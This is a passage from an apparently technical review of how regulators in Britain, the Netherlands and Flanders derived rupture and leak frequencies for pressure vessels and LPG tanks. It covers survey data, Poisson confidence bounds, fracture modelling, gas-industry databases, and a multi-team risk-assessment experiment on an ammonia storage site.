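Like COVO, HSE had a second way to estimate the rate. In 1981 the Safety and Reliability Directorate (SRD), part of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, studied chlorine storage at a water treatment plant. Its fault tree gave a rate of 41 cpm for catastrophic vessel failure. HSE set this result aside as over-conservative because it thought the analysts had chosen pessimistic inputs.

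COVO's fault tree, also for chlorine vessels and published in the same year, gave 0.74 cpm, so the two trees differ by a factor of 55. Real differences between the installations may explain some of this gap, but most of it probably comes from the inputs and from what each team counted as a failure, since both trees describe the same kind of vessel holding the same substance.

COVO's tree agreed with the reduced rate of 1 cpm and appeared to confirm it. SRD's tree agreed almost exactly with the unreduced survey rate of 42 cpm, so by the same reasoning it should have confirmed that rate. HSE's inspectors may have had good technical grounds for rejecting it. But if analysts accept a method's results when they match the expected value and call them over-conservative when they do not, the method provides little independent support for that value.

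### Holes of different sizes

HSE also gives rates for smaller failures: 5 cpm each for 50 mm and 25 mm holes, 10 cpm for a 13 mm hole and 40 cpm for a 6 mm hole. Nussey found no justification for this division by hole size. HSE's entry for pressure vessels repeats his conclusion that the failure frequencies are "soundly based and justified", but does not mention the missing justification.

How leaks are divided by hole size can affect a risk estimate as much as the total leak frequency. *Essence of the accuracy and acceptability of failure rate data* (2018), a poster from the consultancy Risktec, compares three such divisions for an offshore installation. With holes of 10, 25 and 50 mm, the estimated loss of life was about ten times lower than with either of the other two. Outflow grows with the area of the hole, so moving even a few leaks from 6 mm to 50 mm changes the result substantially.

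HSE is more open about another judged figure in the same entry, the chance that one bursting vessel destroys its neighbour. HSE assumes that half of all splits along the vessel's seam would drive the vessel into its neighbour, and that a quarter of those impacts would burst the neighbour too. This gives one-eighth of the catastrophic failure rate, or 0.25 cpm at the normal value. HSE calls the result "very much an estimate" and advises inspectors to seek help if it dominates the risk. An inspector who thinks a quarter is too high can replace it and see how the result changes, which is impossible with the hole sizes.

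### Turner's review and HSE's reply

In 2001 Turner independently reviewed HSE's figures and called them slightly optimistic, meaning the true failure rates were probably somewhat higher. HSE kept its values and cites two 2006 reviews in support. Keeley and Prinja, in an internal report for HSE's laboratory, recommended keeping the values unless new information suggested otherwise. Nussey, who also had ties to HSE, agreed.

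A slight difference is small beside a confidence interval that spans a factor of four before anyone has made an adjustment. If a regulator changed its rates every time a reviewer preferred a somewhat different number, planning zones would keep changing without anyone knowing more about vessels. However, a weakness of the rule that Keeley and Prinja proposed is that it favours whichever value came first, and the first value here had no stronger evidence behind it than a moderately higher one would have had.

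HSE also declined to lower its failure rate for tanks of liquefied petroleum gas (LPG). A 1983 industry survey found no catastrophic failures in 280,000 vessel-years, from which HSE derived a rate below 2.5 cpm. Extending the survey to 1992, assuming no tank had failed in the meantime, reduced this to 0.94 cpm. HSE stayed at 2 cpm because 95% of the surveyed tanks held less than a tonne, and larger ones might behave differently. That is a sensible use of judgement, and it suggests that HSE was not simply looking for low numbers.

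The 2017 edition therefore still gives 2 cpm as the normal value. HSE writes that its generic rates date from the early 1980s, when it derived them to assess chlorine plants, and that they "have an established pedigree". It recommends starting from the chlorine values for other pressure vessels. It warns that it never intended any of its rates for a plant's own safety report, although they may be used there if nothing better exists.

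### The Flemish rates

Flanders has its own official rates, in Vlaamse overheid's *Handboek Faalfrequenties 2009* (2009). Analysts who write safety reports there must use them in preference to others in the literature. For a pressurised storage tank above ground, the handbook gives 0.32 cpm each for a rupture and for the loss of the whole contents in ten minutes. Both rates are 3.2 cpm for a process vessel and 0.1 cpm for a tank that is buried or under a mound.

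These figures also lead back to Smith and Warwick. The consultancy Technica had gone through the survey again and kept only failures of the vessel itself, up to the first flange on each connecting pipe. Eleven of the 13 catastrophic failures were damage to pipe connections and fittings, so two remained:

2 ÷ 310,000 = 0.0000065 per vessel-year = 6.5 cpm

The Flemish rupture rate for a process vessel is half this figure, and the rate for a storage tank is a tenth of the process vessel rate.

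The equal split between sudden and ten-minute releases is based on the same two failures. Vlaamse overheid explains that one was clearly a rupture and the other looked more like an outflow over ten minutes, so a 50–50 split seemed appropriate. Two cases are too few to establish that, because even if only one in ten such failures were sudden, there would be an 18% chance of finding one of each kind. The notes also describe the ten-minute release as a purely computational device, introduced because dispersion models give unreliable results between a burst and a steady jet.

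The Flemish handbook bases its leak frequencies on the 44 leaks that Technica had kept, which total about 142 cpm, and divides them by size with a formula from offshore data. The share of leaks larger than a diameter d, in millimetres, is (0.1 ÷ d) raised to the power 0.43. This gives 14% for holes above 10 mm, but the handbook uses 16%, split equally between medium and large leaks, and counts the remaining 84% as small.

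HSE doesn't explain its division, but it is surprisingly similar if its holes of 6 and 13 mm both count as small. The shares are then 83%, 8% and 8%. Because the offshore data came later, this match could give HSE's figures some support. However, the Flemish boundary is at 10 mm, which would reduce HSE's share of small leaks to 67%.

One Flemish judgement concerns the hole size assumed for small leaks, so comparing only the frequencies of small leaks in different handbooks will miss it. The formula implies that a small leak behaves on average like a hole 2 mm wide. The Flemish figures instead use 10 mm, the top of the class, because the formula was considered unreliable in that range. A 10 mm hole lets out 25 times as much.

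### The values side by side

Logtenberg's 1998 review for the Dutch research organisation TNO covered more than 180 documents and gave the median published value for each type of release. The table shows these medians beside the official rates.

| Source (all values in cpm) | Largest release | Next largest | Smaller leaks | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple Book, storage default | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | Whole contents at once; whole contents in ten minutes; 10 mm hole. No corrosion, vibration fatigue, operating errors or external impact |
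| Purple Book, excluded causes added | 5.5 | 5.5 | 10 | The same releases, with operating errors or external impact possible |
| HSE, pressure vessels | 2–6 | 5 | 55 | Catastrophic failure; 50 mm hole; holes of 25, 13 and 6 mm together. Includes 1 cpm for external hazards |
| Vlaamse overheid, storage above ground | 0.32 | 0.32 | 14 | Rupture; whole contents in ten minutes; leaks of all sizes together |
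| Vlaamse overheid, process vessel | 3.2 | 3.2 | 142 | The same releases |
| Logtenberg, medians | 10 | 50 | 100 | Middle published values, from sources with differing definitions |

The highest value is about 30 times the lowest in the first column and more than 150 times the lowest in the second. The rows describe different events and different vessels, so a planner who took them as rival measurements of one quantity would wrongly conclude that experts know almost nothing about it.

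The choice of row can still decide whether a house is allowed near a tank. Suppose the loss of the tank's whole contents would kill a person at a given spot with a probability of 0.3. If we add the rates for the two large releases, the individual risk there is about 0.2 cpm with the Flemish storage rate, 0.3 with the Dutch default and 3.3 with the Dutch rate with the excluded causes. HSE's catastrophic failure rate alone gives 0.6 to 1.8 cpm. The Dutch limit for housing is 1 cpm, so a house at that spot would be legal with HSE's lower value and illegal with its median.

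### How much the excluded causes explain

HSE's normal value of 2 cpm is four times the Dutch 0.5, but it includes 1 cpm for external hazards such as vehicles, aircraft, floods and collapsing structures, and the Dutch default leaves out external impact. Without these hazards, HSE's value is 1 cpm, the same as the Purple Book's total for losing the whole contents. That total is arguably the right match for HSE's catastrophic failure, because HSE does not list a ten-minute release. Different causes and definitions can therefore account for the whole gap at HSE's normal value.

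They cannot account for HSE's upper value of 6 cpm. Subtracting 1 cpm leaves 5 cpm, which is five times the Dutch total. That remainder is a judgement about how good the vessel and its site are.

Adding the causes that the Dutch rate excludes moves it from below HSE's rate to above it. Uijt de Haag and Ale add 10 cpm for operating errors and external impact together, which brings the Dutch total to 11 cpm, nearly twice HSE's upper value. HSE allows only 1 cpm for external hazards and includes operating errors in the rest of its rate. The British and Dutch figures therefore differ much more on the causes that the Dutch default leaves out than on failures of the vessel itself.

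Some evidence on those causes comes from HSE. In *Immediate and Underlying Causes of Vessel Failures*, Hurst analysed 230 incidents in which a vessel or its attached equipment released something dangerous. The shares below exclude cases where equipment was defective for an unknown reason.

| Direct cause | Share of known causes |
|---|---|
| Overpressure | 45.2% |
| Operating error | 24.5% |
| Temperature, mostly external fire | 11.2% |
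| Corrosion | 6.3% |
| Impact | 5.6% |
| Other causes | 7.3% |

Operating error and impact together make up 30%. If that share applied to ruptures, excluding both would reduce a rate by a factor of 1.4, whereas the Purple Book's addition implies a factor of 11. Counting every case of overpressure as operating error, which is certainly too generous, would raise the 1.4 only to 4.

The comparison is rough because Hurst's incidents include failures of valves and sight glasses, and because he had no figures for exposure, so his shares describe the mix of failures but not their rate. The Purple Book also applies its addition only to vessels subject to such causes, where those causes should account for a larger share of failures than average. Still, an elevenfold increase looks more like another round number from the engineers' scale than a result of counting failures.

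The figures also differ in how they treat fire. HSE's catastrophic failure rate of 2 cpm for LPG tanks covers only "cold" failures. HSE gives a separate rate of 10 cpm for a BLEVE (boiling liquid expanding vapour explosion), in which a fire heats the tank until it bursts. An analyst who copied only the 2 cpm would leave out five-sixths of HSE's total for the tank's destruction. For a completely buried tank, HSE sets the BLEVE rate to zero and keeps the cold rate unchanged.

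### How much the meaning of catastrophic failure explains

The 1981 survey gives an unusually direct measure of how the definition of failure affects the rate. Smith and Warwick called a failure catastrophic if the vessel or component leaked or needed major repair or replacement, and they found 13. Technica kept only failures of the vessel itself with a large outflow, and found two. The narrower definition therefore reduces the rate by a factor of 6.5, from 42 to 6.5 cpm, without relying on any judgement about how much better modern vessels are.

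HSE divided 42 cpm by ten to get its median of about 4 cpm. Dividing 6.5 cpm by ten gives 0.65 cpm, the Flemish total for a storage tank. Both figures start from the same survey and involve the same round factor, so nearly all of the difference between them comes from what each side counted as a failure.

How to interpret HSE's rate depends on whether the reduction was meant to cover this change of definition. If the 42 cpm included many broken pipe fittings that could never empty a vessel quickly, part of the tenfold reduction removes them. The allowance for good standards would then be a factor of only about 1.6 at the median, or 3.2 at the normal value, and HSE's figures would look cautious. If the inspectors were thinking only of standards, their rate still includes failures of fittings that an analyst may count again under pipework. On either reading, 2 cpm is easier to defend than if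 "high standards" were its only justification.

The leak rates have the same problem to a lesser degree. HSE's 55 cpm includes 40 cpm for 6 mm holes, which a Dutch analyst would not model separately, so the gap with the Dutch 10 cpm is smaller than it seems. HSE's rate for a 13 mm hole is 10 cpm, the same as the Dutch rate for a 10 mm hole. The Flemish rate for small leaks from storage tanks is 12 cpm.

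### What is left to judgement

After these corrections, the remaining differences come mostly from how much each country lowers the failure rate for a well-maintained storage tank. The Dutch and Flemish figures both put the rate for storage tanks at a tenth of the rate for process vessels. HSE's general entry for pressure vessels has no such reduction. If a Flemish analyst classified a vessel as process equipment instead of storage, the total rate for losing its contents would rise from 0.64 to 6.4 cpm, an increase larger than the range between HSE's lower and upper values.

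Both of the failures behind the Flemish rate were due to overloading. One could argue for the factor on the grounds that a storage tank contains no reaction that could run out of control, so it should be overloaded less often. But uncontrolled reactions accounted for only 16% of the overpressure cases in Hurst's incidents, while explosions and fires, which can also affect storage tanks, accounted for 40%. Even if storage is safer, that is not evidence that the factor is ten.

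Logtenberg's medians are harder to explain this way. Adding the excluded causes brings the Dutch rate for a sudden release to 5.5 cpm, within a factor of two of his 10. For the next largest release, it leaves a ninefold gap between 5.5 and 50 cpm. His medians pool many sources with different vessels, causes and definitions, so nobody can tell how much each difference contributes to that gap without going back to every source.

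### Copies and common ancestors

The ranges behind the medians are much wider. In the documents Logtenberg collected, the highest published value is about 1,000 times the lowest for one of the two large releases and about 12,000 times the lowest for the other. He also found that many authors had copied data more than 25 years old, which in 1998 meant data from before about 1973, earlier than the last of Smith and Warwick's surveys.

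Published failure rates vary widely for gaskets, the seals in pipe joints, as well as for vessels. Risktec lists five gasket rates, from 26,000 cpm in the Rasmussen report, a nuclear safety study, to 5 cpm in the British data for land-use planning, a factor of about 5,000. Engineers replace gaskets routinely, so the rarity of failures cannot be the only reason for such spreads. For gaskets, the most likely explanation is that some authors counted every drip and others only a serious loss of the seal.

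Copying distorts any average of published rates. If ten authors copy one survey and one author carries out a new survey, the median of their eleven values is the old survey's result. Logtenberg's medians are taken across publications, so a widely copied value influences them more than a carefully measured value published only once. The width of a range has a similar defect because it depends only on the two most extreme values.

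Five entries in HSE's bibliography for pressure vessels, dated between 1989 and 1994, give a catastrophic failure rate of exactly 6.5 cpm. Four are by Technica and one is a guide from the oil company BP. HSE notes beside one of the Technica entries that it uses Smith and Warwick's data, and dividing Technica's two remaining failures by 310,000 vessel-years gives 6.5 cpm. The other four entries very probably repeat this figure rather than being independent results.

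For two failures in 310,000 vessel-years, the Flemish notes give a 99% confidence interval from 0.48 to 30 cpm, a factor of about 60. Five separate surveys of that size with two failures each would total ten failures in 1,550,000 vessel-years, and the interval would shrink to roughly 2.4 to 14 cpm, a factor of about 6. Five copies of one survey would leave the factor at about 60, because agreement between sources adds evidence only to the extent that each source could have given a different result.

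Copying also introduces errors. HSE's bibliography gives the COVO rate as 6 cpm, while Nussey, Beerens and Pasman all read it as 1 cpm. Vlaamse overheid reports 13 catastrophic failures in Smith and Warwick's survey on one page and 12 two pages later. HSE's bibliography also lists two rates from a 1972 textbook by Green and Bourne: 3.0 failures per million hours for a general pressure vessel and 0.3 for one of high standard. On the next page, it lists the same two values from a 1986 edition of Lees's handbook on loss prevention, but per million years.

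The two entries differ by a factor of 8,760, the number of hours in a year. In cpm, Green and Bourne's general rate is about 26,000 and Lees's is 3. The matching digits strongly suggest that somebody changed the unit by mistake, either in one of the books or in HSE's list. An analyst looking for a plausible rupture rate would notice nothing wrong with 3 cpm, because it is well within the range of the other values.

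The main national figures are also related. COVO used the surveys that Phillips, Smith and Warwick had published by 1974. The HSE and Flemish figures used the later survey from 1981, which covers 1962 to 1978 and so overlaps with the period of the 1974 survey. Uijt de Haag and Ale found that their rate for gas cylinders agreed with the one in the 1994 Flemish handbook, which already took its pressure-vessel data from Technica's version of the 1981 survey. If the handbook's cylinder rate had a similar origin, the agreement shows little more than the continued use of British data on boilers and vessels from the 1960s and 1970s.

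Because analysts in three countries started from nearly the same failures, sampling luck explains little of the difference between their results. The gap between 0.64 cpm in Flanders and HSE's upper value of 6 cpm therefore mostly reflects differences in how competent people define a failure and how much they trust a good tank. This range is not a confidence interval for the true rate, which could lie outside it if the old surveys are a poor guide to modern tanks.

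## What failure records can establish about rare ruptures

A long enough count of ruptures would settle whether storage vessels fail at the Flemish 0.64 cpm or at HSE's upper value of 6 cpm. The estimate itself is simple: the number of failures, n, divided by the exposure, T, in vessel-years. When n is very small, luck can move this estimate a long way, so analysts calculate bounds as well. They usually assume that vessels fail independently and at a constant rate λ. The count then follows the Poisson distribution:

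P(n failures) = e^(−λT) × (λT)ⁿ ÷ n!

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of recording so few failures. At any higher rate, that chance would be even smaller.

### How much experience a low rate requires

With no failures, the formula reduces to e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives λT = 3.00, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the exposure. Bounding the rate at 1 cpm therefore takes about 3 million vessel-years without a failure, and 0.1 cpm takes about 30 million. If there is a single failure, the exposure needed for the same bound rises by more than half.

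| Failures in the record | 50% upper bound | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 ÷ T | 3.00 ÷ T |
| 1 | 1.68 ÷ T | 4.74 ÷ T |
| 2 | 2.67 ÷ T | 6.30 ÷ T |
| 3 | 3.67 ÷ T | 7.75 ÷ T |

The 50% bound is a central estimate with little safety margin, because at that rate there would be an even chance of a record as good as the observed one.

Even if no vessel in Smith and Warwick's 1981 survey had failed, its 310,000 vessel-years would have given a 95% upper bound of 9.7 cpm, so the survey could not have confirmed the Dutch rate of 1 cpm. HSE's limit of 2.5 cpm for LPG tanks, based on 280,000 vessel-years without a failure, also looks weaker because it matches the 50% upper bound, whereas the 95% bound is 10.7 cpm.

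The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, also reinterpreted the 1981 survey. Like Technica, it counted two catastrophic failures instead of 13, and it gave a rate of 6.5 cpm with limits of 1.1 and 20.3 cpm. These limits match a two-sided 90% interval. If the true rate were 20.3 cpm, one would expect 6.3 failures in 310,000 vessel-years, and the chance of seeing two or fewer would be 5%. If it were 1.1 cpm, one would expect about a third of a failure, and the chance of seeing two or more would also be 5%. The Flemish notes give a wider interval for the same two failures, 0.48 to 30 cpm, only because they use 99% confidence. Without the confidence levels, a reader might think that CCPS had better data.

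All of HSE's values, from 2 to 6 cpm, lie within the CCPS limits, but the Dutch rate of 1 cpm is just below them. So even on the narrow definition of failure, the surveyed vessels probably ruptured more often than the Dutch rate implies.

### No failures in 3.36 million vessel-years

LPG tanks are numerous enough to provide the millions of vessel-years that the zero-failure rule requires. O'Donnell, Phillips and Winter (2004), in *A New Estimate of the Likelihood of Spontaneous Catastrophic Failure*, looked for what the industry calls cold catastrophic failure, in which a tank in normal operation breaks open because a manufacturing defect has grown into a brittle fracture. They excluded fires, vehicle impacts and external corrosion. Their scope is fairly close to the conditions the Purple Book attaches to its rate of 1 cpm.

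They searched ten accident databases, which claimed to cover over 50,000 events between them, though many events appeared more than once and the true number was probably nearer 20,000. Four candidates survived the screening, and the team rejected all four. For tanks holding more than about 6,600 kg they estimated the following exposure:

0.36 million (North America) + 1.2 million (Europe) + 1.8 million (elsewhere) = 3.36 million vessel-years

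With no failures, the 50% bound is 0.69 ÷ 3.36 million, or 0.2 cpm, and the 95% bound is 0.9 cpm. O'Donnell and colleagues also repeated the calculation as if one failure had occurred, in case they had missed or misjudged one. That gives a rate of 0.3 cpm, with a 95% interval reaching 1.7 cpm. (The interval is two-sided. On the one-sided basis of their zero-failure figures, the limit would be 1.4 cpm.)

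Nussey, reviewing the same survey for HSE, counted only a third of its vessel-years, or 1.12 million, as relevant and arrived at about 1 cpm. With no failures in that time, the 50% bound is 0.6 cpm and the 95% bound is 2.7 cpm. Assuming one failure gives 0.9 cpm, which is close to his figure. If the true rate were 1 cpm, the chance of seeing no failures would be 3% over all the vessel-years and 33% over a third of them. The survey is therefore good evidence against 1 cpm only if one accepts nearly all of its vessel-years.

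O'Donnell and colleagues claim more than either calculation supports. They conclude that the rate for large tanks is no more than 0.1 cpm. That is half their own 50% bound, and establishing it at 95% confidence would take nine times the exposure they had. BP funded the work and contributed technically. The conclusion suited an owner of LPG tanks because it implied that the assessed risk of LPG storage could come down. HSE still kept its rate of 2 cpm.

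### The model behind the lower figure

The claim of 0.1 cpm depends on a computer model of fracture. For each of three actual tanks, the model randomly drew a defect size and a steel toughness 10 million times, and checked whether the defect would reach the size at which the tank breaks. It then excluded cases in which the tank would have burst in the proof test, when the manufacturer fills a new tank with water at perhaps 1.4 times its design pressure. It also excluded cases in which the test would have squeezed the steel around the defect and so protected it.

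For a 105 cubic metre tank in Scotland, the simulated failures fell from 7,003 to 58 after the proof test and to 5 after the protective effect. To get a yearly rate, the team divided the remaining probability by an assumed average age of 15 years. The proof test removes more than 99% of the failures, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that every tank had a proper one, which is more reasonable for a mass-produced tank than for many other vessels. The test also gives a physical reason to believe that LPG tanks are unusually safe, which the vessel count alone could not provide.

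Some of the model's inputs are less well supported. The defect sizes came from thick steel vessels that the British nuclear industry had cut up and examined, and later work suggested that small defects might be ten times as common. Raising the pressure from its normal level to the safety valve setting multiplied the failure rate by about 100. O'Donnell and colleagues judged such overpressure too rare to matter, but they based this on "anecdotal information". The model is independent of the accident count, so the agreement between the two is some evidence for the estimate. The model still depends on expert judgement, because someone had to choose the defects, the proof test and the frequency of overpressure.

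### What counts as a failure

The four rejected candidates show how much depends on a definition when the count is close to zero.

| Vessel | What happened | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide tank, UK, 1986 | Catastrophic failure | Always ran at −30°C or below, colder than LPG tanks usually are; carbon dioxide can corrode steel |
| Propane tank, Japan, 1962 | Weld failed | Unpressurised; hydrogen sulphide had helped the crack to grow |
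| Ethene degassing drum, US, 1984 | Tore open from a weld defect | Gross overpressure from a badly designed vent |
| Natural gas liquids vessel, US, 1984 | Brittle failure at −23°C | Corrosion had jammed the relief valve shut |

O'Donnell and colleagues found further reports on three of the four, which left one, apparently the carbon dioxide tank, that they could not conclusively reject. The rejections are sensible for a study of sound tanks holding pure LPG in normal operation. But the fourth vessel burst because a relief valve had jammed, and a rupture from that cause still endangers people nearby. An analyst who uses the low rate in a QRA therefore has to get the frequency of failures from overpressure and corrosion from another source.

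Putting the four failures back into the count would not solve this. Four failures in 3.36 million vessel-years would give 1.2 cpm, but those vessel-years cover only LPG tanks, and none of the four vessels was an ordinary LPG tank. A valid calculation would also have to include all the carbon dioxide tanks, degassing drums and similar vessels that survived, which nobody had counted.

Italian figures for small tanks support the same point with more failures. INAIL, which oversees the inspection of pressure equipment in Italy, began organising a national inspection database in 2012. Bragatto, Ansaldi and Delle Site (2013), in *A Pooled Knowledge Basis on Pressure Equipment Failures to Improve Risk Management*, reported an early result of ten major failures in a decade among 1.6 million LPG tanks of up to 13 cubic metres. That is 0.6 cpm, with a 95% Poisson interval of 0.3 to 1.15 cpm. A tank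 of 13 cubic metres holds roughly 6.6 tonnes, so the Italian tanks belong to the small class in the survey by O'Donnell and colleagues, for which the 95% upper bound was 0.0044 cpm.

The Italian rate is about 140 times higher. At that rate, the survey's 679 million small-tank years would have produced more than 400 major failures, but the accident databases yielded no cold catastrophic failures. Most of the gap probably arises because Bragatto and colleagues used a broader definition, which included gas escapes from large holes as well as complete ruptures and was not limited to brittle fracture. But an inspectorate notified of every scrapped tank will also hear of failures that never reach an international accident database. Without descriptions of the ten failures, nobody can tell how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

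### Which vessels, how many, and what went unreported

Pooling large and small LPG tanks would have reduced the 95% bound for large ones from 0.9 to 0.0044 cpm, a factor of about 200, because almost all of the experience comes from small tanks. The fracture model gives a reason not to pool them. The simulated small tank, a Polish one of 3 cubic metres, contains about a hundredth as much weld metal as the large ones, and most defects are in or beside the welds. HSE had the same objection to the earlier British survey of mostly small tanks. Choosing a reference class therefore requires judgement, which evidence can inform.

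The team estimated the 3.36 million vessel-years rather than counting individual tanks. It started from a world total of about 50 million tanks in 2000, using trade association figures and a private communication, and estimated how many were large. Europe had one large tank for about every 50 small ones, and the United States had one for about every 500. If the European ratio had been one to 100, the exposure would have fallen to 2.8 million vessel-years and the 95% bound would have risen to 1.1 cpm. The Poisson bounds leave out this uncertainty because they treat the exposure as known exactly.

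Unreported failures raise the bound in the same way as having fewer vessel-years. If each failure has a probability p of reaching a database, the 95% bound for a clean record of T vessel-years becomes 3 ÷ (p × T). A reporting rate of one half would raise the bound for large LPG tanks from 0.9 to 1.8 cpm. O'Donnell and colleagues argue that the bursting of a large tank is serious enough that someone would report it, though they cannot exclude a forgotten case in America in the 1940s. Their argument is fair for Europe and North America, but 54% of the large-tank experience comes from elsewhere, where they acknowledge the databases are incomplete. Leaving out that experience gives a 95% bound of 1.9 cpm, about twice theirs. Nussey's decision to keep only a third of the exposure therefore looks cautious but reasonable.

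A failure rate based on counted failures also depends partly on judgement. Its advantage is that each judgement enters at a visible point in the calculation, so a critic who disagrees can change it and see how the rate changes.

### Offshore releases

British offshore operators have kept the kind of failure record that chemical plants lack. They report releases of oil and gas to HSE and have filled in questionnaires about how much equipment they had, so analysts know both the number of releases and the amount of equipment they came from. Spouge used this database in 2005 to derive leak frequencies for process equipment, and the industry has since updated the analysis. Because the database contains so many leaks, these frequencies are far better founded than any leak frequencies in the Purple Book.

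Offshore failure records are less useful for ruptures. The largest category in the database is holes wider than 100 mm, and it does not separate a large hole from a complete break, because the two have similar consequences on a crowded platform. Conditions offshore are also harsher, with salt air and cramped layouts. The offshore leak rate for process vessels is 650 chances per million (cpm), nearly eleven times HSE's 60 cpm for onshore vessels. HSE kept its onshore rates rather than adopting the offshore ones.

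### The British-Dutch feasibility study

Bellamy and colleagues tested whether modern failure counts could replace the British and Dutch onshore rates, looking only at failures in the body of a pressure vessel or pipe. They reviewed 63 Dutch accidents, nearly all from 2008 to 2010, and 998 British ones, 23 of which were serious enough for Britain to report to the European Union.

The Dutch accidents at the most hazardous sites included six pipe failures, and the 23 serious British accidents included three relevant pipe failures. Neither set included a pressure-vessel failure. Among the other 975 British accidents, the team found 19 pipe failures and 4 failures of closed storage tanks. It thought some vessels in the records had been wrongly classed as pressure vessels, and it often had to go back to the original narrative to establish what had broken.

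The absence of vessel failures does not bound the failure rate, because the team did not know how many vessels were in service. Keeley and Prinja had the same problem in 2006, when they collected vessel failures for HSE but did not calculate a rate from them. Bellamy and colleagues tried to count the equipment at 20 Dutch and 12 British sites, using safety reports, company contacts and satellite images, but no method gave complete data. Google Earth was fairly reliable for counting spherical tanks, but it cannot show equipment indoors. In the Netherlands, cross-checks showed that the equipment lists in safety reports were unreliable.

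The feasibility study proposed building a database in stages over about ten years. The database would be valuable for pipes and leaks, and for learning why equipment fails, but it would reveal little about how often vessels rupture. If it covered 5,000 pressure vessels (an illustrative number), ten years without a rupture would provide 50,000 vessel-years and a 95% upper bound of 60 cpm, ten times HSE's upper value. Bounding the rate at 1 cpm within ten years would require 300,000 vessels and no ruptures. The study produced no new rates, and HSE's 2017 edition retained the old ones.

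Italy has enough equipment for such a count, but its early results had similar gaps. In the Emilia-Romagna region, inspectors had followed 46,000 items of pressure equipment for five years. HSE's median of 4 cpm implies about one catastrophic failure in those 230,000 item-years, and Bragatto and colleagues found too few to be significant. They thought that the region's data as a whole supported HSE's rates, while the data on LPG tanks suggested lower ones. In the meantime, they regarded HSE's values as suitable for a cautious assessment. Their figure of some 100,000 items for all pressure equipment in service in Italy also needs care, because it cannot include the country's 1.6 million LPG tanks.

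### Borrowing from gas pipelines

When one kind of equipment has no recorded failures, an analyst can use the failure rate of a similar kind that does. Under Dutch rules for revising the official method, analysts should use statistics first, then an analogy, and expert judgement only if both fail. In *On-site natural gas piping*, van Vliet, Gooijer and Laheij (2011) applied these rules to above-ground pipes at natural gas sites. The Dutch industry's records contained no relevant failures, so they used data on Europe's long-distance transmission lines, which are mostly buried.

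Those lines had 63 leaks and 17 ruptures in 3.15 billion metre-years (a metre-year is one metre of pipe in service for one year). The rupture rate is 0.0055 cpm per metre, with a 95% upper bound of 0.008. Seventeen ruptures are enough to make the statistical uncertainty small. The doubt is whether the analogy holds, as a comparison with other official rates shows.

| Pipe | Rupture rate, cpm per metre |
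|---|---|
| Purple Book, wider than 150 mm | 0.1 |
| HSE, process pipe of 300 to 499 mm | 0.07 |
| HSE, fully welded pipeline at a gas site | 0.0065 |
| van Vliet and colleagues, from transmission lines | 0.0055 |

The rate from transmission lines is 18 times lower than the Purple Book's. Gas pipes on a site may well fail that much less often than the average pipe in a chemical works, because they carry a clean gas and have few fittings. But transmission lines are buried, so their failure records don't cover hazards such as forklift collisions. Van Vliet and colleagues say that analysts must add vehicle impacts and lifting accidents separately, and that these might dominate the total. The models for these accidents still needed validation, so most of the total rate may come from unvalidated models rather than failure records.

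The Dutch flange data contained one leak in 1.8 million flange-years, which gives a rate of 0.55 cpm with a 95% upper bound of 2.6 cpm. If the leak had happened a year later, or if a technician had not reported it, the estimate would have been zero. The authors intended their values for a new section of the official Dutch manual on natural gas sites, not as replacements for the general rates at chemical plants.

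### A new database that needs the old rates

Nine European gas network companies have since pooled their records in the Above Ground Installation Failure Frequencies (AGIFF) database. *New International Failure Frequency Database for High Pressure Gas Installations* (Acton, Humphreys and colleagues, 2021) reported 72 incidents in 233,809 unit-years from 2012 to 2018, where a unit is a working part of a site, such as a metering station or a compressor. Only three incidents caused a fire, explosion or similar hazard, a rate of 13 cpm per unit. The other 69 were large releases that could have done so.

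The companies counted units because listing every valve and flange would have been too much work for many of them. This made the database possible, but nobody can use it to calculate a rate per vessel or per metre of pipe. Some of the published intervals are also too narrow. Acton and colleagues use the approximation n ± 1.96√n, which works poorly for small counts. For one blending station incident in 186 unit-years, it gives an upper limit of 0.016 a year, while the exact Poisson limit is 0.030. For a type of unit with no incidents, they use the 50% bound, as HSE apparently did for LPG tanks.

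The rates for individual equipment are offshore leak rates divided by a reduction factor. The factor comes from comparing the offshore rates with HSE's onshore rates, which gave ratios from about 4 for the narrowest pipes to 16 for the widest. Dividing the offshore rates by these ratios largely gives back HSE's rates, so the adjusted figures are not independent of them.

The database did allow a test of the result. For pressure reduction stations, which had the most incidents, the adjusted rates predicted 37 leaks from holes wider than 5 mm, and the companies had reported 41 incidents. The unadjusted offshore rates predicted 182. This is evidence that offshore rates are too high for such stations, though the close match depends on the 5 mm cutoff. For all holes wider than 1 mm, the adjusted rates predict 146 leaks. The fit is worse for compressor stations, where the adjusted rate for holes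 wider than 5 mm is about a fifth of the observed incident rate, and even the adjusted rate for all holes is somewhat below it. Acton and colleagues still describe the adjusted rates as cautious.

The companies had reported no pipe ruptures, and Acton and colleagues could not derive a rupture rate from the offshore data either. They therefore recommend HSE's rupture rates for both pipes and vessels. For a process vessel, this is HSE's median of 4 cpm, which goes back to the 1981 survey.

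## Experiments in which several teams assessed the same plant

Analysts cannot determine from failure records how often storage vessels rupture, so they still choose among figures based on expert judgement. To find out how much a result depends on the analyst, researchers have given several teams the same plant and compared their answers. In the European project ASSURANCE, which ran from May 1998 to April 2001, seven teams analysed one ammonia storage site. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the findings.

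The teams came from organisations that do such work professionally, including HSE, TNO and the consultancy Det Norske Veritas. The published results list them only by number. The site was real, but the coordinators disguised it with invented surroundings and a denser population. The site had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten pressurised tanks of 100 tonnes each, a pipeline, and terminals where ships and trucks unloaded.

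Each team first looked for possible accidents in its own way, and all found the most serious ones. They then agreed on 11 accidents for every team to assess. Six teams gave yearly frequencies, using whatever data and models they preferred. Team 6 instead counted how many independent faults would have to coincide before each accident could happen.

The first results differed so much that the coordinators looked for the causes and found that the teams had assumed different facts about the site. The teams had visited it only once and had to send later questions through the coordinators. In *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses*, Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues warn that the teams had less contact with plant staff than in a normal analysis, so their first results probably differed more than they would in practice.

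For a second round, the project fixed the main assumptions. Every pipe was 10 metres long, and three were in use for 8,000 hours a year. Ships unloaded eight times a year and trucks ten times, and two of the ten pressurised tanks were in use. Teams kept their own failure rates and models.

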